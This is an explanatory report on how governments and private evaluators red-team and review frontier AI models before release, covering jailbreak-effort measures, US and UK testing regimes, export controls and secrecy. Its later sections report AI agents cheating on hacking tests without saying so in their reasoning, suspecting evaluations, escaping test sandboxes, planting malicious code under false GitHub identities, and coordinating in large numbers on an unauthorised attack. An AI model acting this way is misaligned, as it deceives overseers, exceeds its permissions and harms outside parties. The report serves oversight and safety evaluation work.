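About a year later, the centre helped analyse a much larger public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. More capable models were not always more secure.

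Attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less likely. A government team with little time could therefore start with attacks that had beaten the most resistant earlier models. If even those fail, the team knows early that it needs new ideas.

Developers have since made a lot of progress against known attacks. In one of OpenAI's tests, which hides instructions in data from connected apps, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of attacks and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. In a harder test involving search and other tools, GPT-5.1 scored 42.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.0%, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 94.6%. But AgentDojo's 11% also came from known attacks, and the American study showed how quickly such a figure can change when people design new ones. In August 2026, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, an AI model it trained to discover new attacks.

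### Measuring the effort

UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A pass-or-fail score would therefore be useless for comparing safeguards against misuse, so AISI's testers also measure how long an expert takes to find the jailbreak.

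UK AISI compared the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. Its testers broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second system took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The developers had added more layers of protection between the two releases, including real-time filters, so the difference plausibly reflects a real improvement. However, the comparison covers only two systems and one type of harm, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

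Progress was much less consistent elsewhere. Some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and models sometimes answered a harmful request without any jailbreak. Davies found models with published weights 15 times easier to break than closed ones. UK AISI also compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack in a public contest, and found almost no relationship (*R*² = 0.097, meaning that differences in ability accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance). Larkspur therefore can't expect its next chatbot to be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable, and someone will have to work on its safeguards.

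The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the human effort needed. That summer, its testers found many of their GPT-5.6 jailbreaks in only hours. These tests were about cybersecurity, and the testers could see how the filters were responding, so the result doesn't show that safeguards had got worse since the seven-hour result. Developers may well have strengthened their safeguards considerably in 2026, but UK AISI's published times come from tests too different to measure the improvement.

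The cost of a successful attack may be a better measure for comparing models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested all four under the same conditions, and the estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

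Both results could easily be right, even though FAR.AI's ranking looks inconsistent with UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6 Sol in every round. UK AISI had inside information about the safeguards, and before the public release OpenAI worked on blocking the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. FAR.AI published its ranking almost three weeks after that release. A reader who saw only one result could conclude that the model was easy to break, or that it was nearly impossible to break.

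### Whether red-teaming can show that a model is safe

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. This applies even more strongly to red-teaming, because there is no limit to what people can type into a chatbot. A sceptic could add that UK AISI's testers always succeed eventually, so the result is predictable.

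Governments and customers can learn a lot from a test that doesn't prove a model is perfectly safe, such as which of two models is harder to misuse or whether a developer's latest changes helped. People already judge safes this way. The American testing company UL gives a TL-30 rating to a safe that withstands 30 minutes of attack by experts with ordinary tools. Such a safe can still be opened, but it is better than one that lasts five minutes.

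The comparison with safes stops holding once someone has found a jailbreak, because anyone can copy it, whereas a burglar has to spend the time again at every safe. UK AISI's ten-minute success depended on a weakness that somebody else had already made public. The seven hours measure the first attacker's effort, and later attackers may need almost none until the developer notices and fixes the problem. A test of Larkspur's safeguards should therefore also cover how quickly the company detects and blocks a new jailbreak.

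Measured effort answers the objection well only when the same team attacks two models with the same access, the same target and a similar budget. If any of these differ, developers can choose the comparison that most flatters their model. Measured effort also doesn't support a company's claim that its model is safe because it "passed" a red-team test.

Retesting only helps if the developer can still change the product. If Larkspur publishes its chatbot's weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the company can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. UK AISI has studied one alternative, removing harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, it reported that this worked well on biological models with published weights, but that the protection might not survive further training by users.

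## How a government tests a model before release

A government red team can help a developer fix a model only if it gets the model in time. No federal law requires American developers to hand over their models, so they do it voluntarily, through two channels. The older is a set of agreements with NIST's testing centre. President Trump created the other in June 2026 and gave the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

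### Agreements with the testing centre

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. Each company agreed to give the centre access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not require anyone to tell the public about the results.

The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

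A developer typically gives the centre access to an unreleased model, often with some or all of its safeguards removed. The centre's staff test it, sometimes with experts from other agencies, who send their feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Some testing can take place on classified systems, which helps with subjects like nuclear weapons, where even a good test question may be secret. The testers share what they learn with the company, which decides for itself whether to change anything.

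CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on leading models that had not yet been released, according to NIST. The total seems to include tests done after release, and NIST did not list the models, so outsiders can't tell how many new models CAISI tested early enough for the results to affect the launch.

### The June 2026 order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced hacking abilities.

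The agencies had to create a classified benchmark for these abilities and choose a threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST only consults on the review's design. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models will qualify. Classifying the benchmark keeps its questions out of training data, but outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

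Once a model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". These are organisations, such as power companies, that get the model early so they can find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals can use the model to look for them. The developer and the government choose the partners together. The review period was going to be 90 days, but the administration reportedly shortened it after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

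Trump's order also states that nothing in this section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order doesn't cover what happens if the testers find something alarming. In comments to CIO Dive, Jain, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked whether the government would then try to block the release or insist on changes.

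The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and presented it to leading developers on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the developers agreed to it. The White House has not published the text, so most of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed on it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the main terms of the framework, which covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limited access and detailed logs of who uses them. These precautions are sensible because a government store of unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies. Officials from several agencies take part, and they prefer to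 test versions close to the public release. Results from a nearly finished model apply more closely to the final product, but testing that late leaves the developer less time to fix problems.

### Why open models are left out

The framework doesn't cover open models. On safety grounds alone, this is backwards. A developer can't recall an open model, so testing it before release matters more.

The administration has practical reasons for the exemption. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to volunteer for a review by an American intelligence agency. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the administration was more worried about a few closed-model companies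 dominating the industry than about Chinese competition. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they might extend the framework to open models. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

### One model's route to the public

Suppose Larkspur's next model is closed and very good at hacking. The company has an agreement with the testing centre and also volunteers for the NSA's review. Its spring might look like this:

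| Date | What Larkspur does | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Asks whether its unfinished model will be covered | The NSA runs the classified benchmark, and its director designates the model |
| 15 March | Hands over a nearly finished version, with and without safeguards | Several agencies begin the 30-day review, and the centre tests for help with biological and chemical weapons |
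| 5 April | Blocks the jailbreaks that testers have reported and sends the new safeguards | Red-teamers attack the new safeguards |
| 14 April | Releases the model to trusted partners | The 30-day review ends |
| 5 May | Releases the model to the public | The centre may keep testing it |

Larkspur waits 51 days between handing over the model and releasing it to the public. The order accounts for 30 of those days. It doesn't set a length for the period when only trusted partners have the model, and Larkspur has chosen three weeks.

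Thirty days is enough for benchmarks and several rounds of red-teaming, but not for an uplift trial like the one in Boston. Testers in a hurry may also underestimate a model by giving it too little computing power. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limits on computing power changed both how capable models appeared and how fast they seemed to be improving.

Under the order, a model is covered only if it is good enough at hacking. If Larkspur's model were mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology, the NSA would have no reason to designate it, and the government would have to rely on the testing centre's agreement. Larkspur could also refuse to take part at any stage.

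By 1 March, Larkspur's own staff may have been using the model for months. A review at this stage protects the public from a dangerous product but comes too late to prevent an accident inside the company. Chatham House makes the related criticism that restricting models just before release does nothing to control or slow their development.

### Britain's practice

UK AISI works more like the American testing centre than the NSA. It has no classified threshold for choosing models and no fixed review period, and it negotiates access with each developer. In September 2025, Anthropic said that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that their findings had led it to change its defences (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

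Britain also publishes more results for named American models than the United States does. But a developer can stop cooperating at any time. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first, although comparable American organisations had access. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist.

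Anthropic gave no public explanation. The unpublished American framework may restrict sharing with foreign governments, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists this as something outsiders don't know. UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, so the break was not permanent.

### What the tests have found

In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. That 10-point gap amounts to four challenges and is smaller than the 95% margin of error on o1's score, which is about 15 points. Most of the publicly known jailbreaks the testers tried on Claude worked. Both models are long out of date, but the reports are still a good example of what governments can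 publish about a new model without helping criminals.

CAISI has published more about Chinese models. It doesn't need the developer's permission to test an open model, because it can download the weights. In September 2025, it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker.

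CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win customers abroad, so these comparisons need careful reading. A later result on hacking ability, however, has support from outside the United States, because CAISI and UK AISI ran the test jointly. In July 2026, they found that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was behind the leading closed American models.

UK AISI's reports from 2026 show models' hacking ability rising quickly. The institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into through a long series of steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these attacks from start to finish. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview, an early release of Anthropic's model, completed one range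 in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These results show that the model can complete the attacks, but ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and 3 out of 10 is consistent with anything from about 7% to 65%.

In July, UK AISI found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays that small and a government review holds back a model because of its hacking ability, criminals may be able to download an equally capable open model for free within about half a year. A delay of that length still gives trusted partners time to repair their systems, but the case for keeping the model from the public for much longer is weak.

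### Whether a test has ever changed a release

Government tests have led developers to change safeguards. OpenAI worked on blocking the jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 before its full launch. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could browse the web for its users. By combining them with a hijacking attack, CAISI's staff could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, though CAISI found them after the product went on sale.

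The US government has also delayed a release. OpenAI planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on 26 June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was released only to a small group of partners "at the request of the US government". The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had shown the government what the models could do before the launch, so a test result may have prompted the request, but neither side has published such a result.

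Claude Fable 5 is a clearer example of a model that went on sale despite a worrying result. Anthropic said that before the launch on 9 June, the American and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz (2026). But on launch day, UK AISI's red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote that within a few hours his team had found a jailbreak that produced harmful answers to single questions, and that after two more days it sometimes worked for multi-step attacks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The team must therefore have started before the launch.

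There seems to be no public case of a government cancelling or withdrawing a model because of a test the government ran before release. The US government did force a model off the market three days after the Fable 5 launch, but it acted on a report from Amazon.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Amazon took its concerns about Fable 5 to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

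The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts.

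Anthropic later tested less capable models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that every one could reproduce the only working exploit in Amazon's report. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers very little that they couldn't already get. Officials may still have had other reasons to worry, since the government did not publish its evidence.

The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because they might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Such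 an order, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect without public consultation. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The department had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it is doubtful that it could. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the border but the model's weights stay on the server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The letter also applied to every country, although the rule it cited covers only a few.

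Rozenshtein nevertheless finds the government's legal theory plausible on its face. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify as such information. That would more easily justify controlling dangerous answers than banning all foreign use, unless the safeguards were too weak to block those answers while allowing other use. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government's later withdrawal may leave the legal questions unsettled.

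On 26 June, Lutnick let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. By then Anthropic had been working with the government on a new filter, which blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, according to Anthropic. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

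CAISI tested the models after the decision to restrict them, so its tests could only help reverse that decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that the agencies had not reviewed the matter together before the decision and did not have to.

### How voluntary the review is

Lutnick sent his letter ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409. The letter doesn't formally conflict with the order, because the order rules out licensing only under its own section on frontier models, and Lutnick relied on export law. But a developer can decline the voluntary review and still need a licence.

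The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, calls the system licensing in practice, though not in name. OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government acted against its main rival. When the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests that the release needed the department's permission, although the process is voluntary.

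A developer now has good reason to treat a government request as an order, although the administration could answer that it used this power against only one company, in what it considered an emergency, and that OpenAI's delay lasted less than two weeks. An ordinary licensing system would at least have published criteria and a way to appeal. Anthropic wants Congress to write rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

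### Models that notice the test

Even a well-organised test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. An alignment evaluation examines whether a model follows its developer's and users' intentions, for instance by giving it a chance to sabotage its work. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases.

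Considering the possibility doesn't mean the model was sure of it or behaved better as a result. To interpret the 96%, a reader would also want to know how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work. Its good behaviour may carry over to real use if it nearly always suspects a test, but the results could be far too reassuring if it suspects one only during tests.

Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic, but models are good at finding clues. In April 2026, UK AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out when some of the research took place.

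Testers can't rely only on what a model writes while it reasons, either. AISI's July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found that every model it covered tried to cheat on hacking tests at least some of the time. Attempts included searching online for the solution and attacking the software that ran the test. Models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when staff asked about it afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. A model that suspects it is being tested could leave that out of its reasoning too.

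When a model notices that it is being tested, the main problem is that it becomes harder to judge how the model will behave in use. Hacking tests are less affected because a model can't fake an ability it lacks, though it might deliberately do badly. Before publishing hacking test results, UK AISI reads the transcripts to check that cheating hasn't raised the scores. This takes time, which is scarce in a 30-day review.

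### Agents that got out

A model may be more dangerous when it mistakes the real world for a test than when it notices that it is being tested. UK AISI came close to seeing this mistake in July 2026. It ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see the models' full ability.

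In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to solve its challenge by planting malicious code in a real open-source project. It created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, proposed the code, and used a second false identity to recommend it. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. In a statement quoted by Willison, UK AISI said it could not tell how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

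UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The test conditions were far from normal use, so the figures don't measure how often customers would see such behaviour. The incident also shows that the most informative test of a hacking model can be the most dangerous, because it combines the model's full ability with a difficult goal and real tools.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed similar accidents in 2026, in which agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In OpenAI's case, several agents worked together during an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished its testing framework only weeks after agents had breached companies. By September, Anthropic had disclosed its fourth hacking incident,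 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The American framework's secure storage and access logs mainly protect against people who might steal or misuse a model. Containing the model itself is a different problem. In one UK AISI test, staff had accidentally made the task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed because those systems were well protected, but a less experienced government office might not have stopped it.

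Testers could reduce the danger by cutting off internet access, giving agents fake websites and simulated people, and having someone watch each run with the power to stop it. The first two measures make a test less realistic and perhaps easier for the model to recognise as a test. UK AISI described changes to its security in October 2026 and said more work remained.

Anthropic accepted that failures in both its model's behaviour and its security controls had contributed to the British incident, and it paused some outside hacking tests. In simulations it ran afterwards, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

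## Secrecy, money and independence of government testers

UK AISI disclosed how many unauthorised actions its agents took on the live internet in July 2026, although the number was embarrassing. The American testing centre had largely stopped publishing results on models the month before.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy Larkspur's chatbot, which a government office has tested. To rely on the test, the hospital needs to know how the office ran it, what the chatbot scored, and whether the office had any reason to prefer a particular result. Publishing the method and score can partly make up for a tester's stake in the result, because other people can repeat the test or look for mistakes. Otherwise the hospital can only trust the office. CAISI had a stake when it compared Chinese and American models, for example, but anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and try to jailbreak the model.

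### The halt to publication

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while the government implemented the order. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

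Rivalry may also have contributed. According to Gizmodo, officials were fighting over who should review the most powerful models, and some thought the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

An instruction was enough to stop CAISI from publishing because its agreements with developers did not require it to publish. In November, ABC News reported that the centre was still not publishing its research, and that in August Congress had started asking why. There was at least one exception, the joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July.

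The government no longer publishes the scores of new American models, but NIST still publishes guidance on methods, including how to calculate a margin of error for a model's score. In the second half of 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation and released drafts on custom assessments, uplift trials, attacks on AI systems and risk management.

### The framework and the lawsuit

The NSA's review is more secret than the centre's tests, because outsiders can't see the method either. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for the review, but it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was not classified, although the benchmark and the threshold were, as Constantin (2026) explains in *The White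 House says its AI framework is done*. An official reportedly said that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" the contents to everyone.

The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will get the details. According to CBS News, the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

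Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had requested the text and related records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued four federal agencies to get them. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) shows in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, but officials had blacked out nearly everything in them.

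Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners, the legal basis, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government programme for sharing and repairing software flaws. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement in September.

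The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the list:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- Another 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a model.
- The last record is a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on the legal basis.

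The government's national security argument for withholding the framework seems to conflict with what the official said in August, because it relies on Exemption 1, which covers only properly classified information. Both statements could still be true, since American rules allow the government, under certain conditions, to classify a document after someone has requested it. The government also cited an exemption that protects internal advice and drafts. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request and told Mitchell that final decisions like this one are "textbook public records". Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments by early November.

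### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. If Larkspur knew that the NSA reviewed every model that solved at least 60% of its hacking tasks, the company could submit a version that solved 58% and improve it later. Published questions would end up in training data. Criminals would learn which model to use from a report that one was unusually good at attacking power stations, and the report would also help foreign governments and rival developers. The government says it derived the names of the trusted partners from developers' confidential customer lists. A thief could also use those names to find out which companies had a copy of, or early access to, an unreleased model.

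These reasons justify hiding the threshold, the questions and the details of successful attacks, but they don't justify hiding everything. UK AISI publishes how often named models complete its simulated attacks, and those figures don't give criminals instructions. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) explicitly leaves the classified benchmark and thresholds out of its request. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". NIST publishes drafts of its own frameworks while they are evolving, which weakens the defenders' other argument for secrecy, that the framework was still evolving.

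Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director on 26 June, asking the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should have a role in testing. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

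Secrecy also favours companies that were invited to preview the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups from the left and the right want the framework published. If Larkspur was not invited, it would have to decide whether to volunteer for a review before it could read the rules. Invited companies may not know much more, since some people in the industry told Mitchell they had received little guidance on how the framework would work.

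Protect Democracy worries about favouritism and, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), accuses the administration of having used its regulatory power to play companies off against one another. There is no public evidence that officials chose trusted partners unfairly, but outsiders would have trouble detecting unfair choices without published criteria.

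Delaying publication of test results would address much of the worry about attackers. Security researchers often keep a software flaw secret for about 90 days so that the company can fix it, and then publish. The government could do something similar with test results. Open models catch up with closed ones at hacking within about half a year, so a report delayed that long would probably give criminals little information they couldn't find themselves.

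### Money, leadership and the White House

The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. OpenAI used 700,000 chip-hours to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that search would have cost about $1.4 million, a seventh of the centre's annual budget. A centre this small has to choose carefully what to test and rely heavily on developers' help.

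The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns lost the job in April 2026 after four days because of ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Chris Fall took over later that month and left after about three months. The Commerce Department said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that it expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was also running it.

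The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies, contradictory views on regulation and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI.

Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices, according to ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

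Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, and neither described a case in which the White House had changed a finding. The centre was also never fully independent, since the commerce secretary answers to the president. UK AISI is part of a government department too, and British ministers also want AI companies to invest in their country. But UK AISI publishes many of its results, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if it is too lenient with a company.

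The NSA has a different kind of stake because it breaks into foreign networks and could use a model that is very good at hacking. During the review, the government may have such a model before any outside partner does. Nothing public suggests that the NSA has misused this access, but an agency that could benefit from a model isn't an ideal judge of when others should get it.

Government testers also depend on the companies they test. A developer embarrassed by a published report can refuse to hand over its next model. Anthropic has withheld one model from UK AISI before release, though there is no public evidence that it was retaliating.

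### Private evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have recently told the public more about some American models than the government has. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They published their analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the groups found from about 1,300 transcripts that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

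Continuing access is a better safeguard than access by invitation, because a company can choose not to invite anyone after an accident. Anthropic (*An update on independent evaluators*) and OpenAI (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*) announced continuing-access arrangements in late 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, and other evaluators with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
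| Access | Much like an employee's, for the METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Control over reports | Can require narrow redactions from METR but can't veto its reports; other evaluators have more limited rights to publish | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR's broad access at Anthropic is better for finding problems that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more groups, so outside scrutiny of OpenAI depends less on a good relationship with any one of them.

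Even narrow redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November 2026, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up, so readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR was still willing to criticise its host, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

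Private evaluators can't entirely replace government ones. A group without security clearances can't use classified knowledge about nuclear weapons to test whether a model gives dangerous help. Both companies also chose their own evaluators.

### Proposals for independent testers

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the non-profit Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director can both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. If the NSA sets the threshold too high, it will miss dangerous models, and no outside expert will be able to notice.

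Liu wants federally funded research and development centres to act as assessors. These are private organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that do long-term research for a government agency. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The ones Liu names already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that an electricity company, for example, could see whether it qualified.

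These centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the ones Liu names. The centres would probably still catch technical mistakes, which is worth the extra time and money, but they might hesitate to criticise the NSA's judgement. The public would learn nothing more unless someone published the results.

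The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new centre at the Commerce Department to test AI models. The centre would also help promote American exports, which would give it an interest in American models doing well in its tests.

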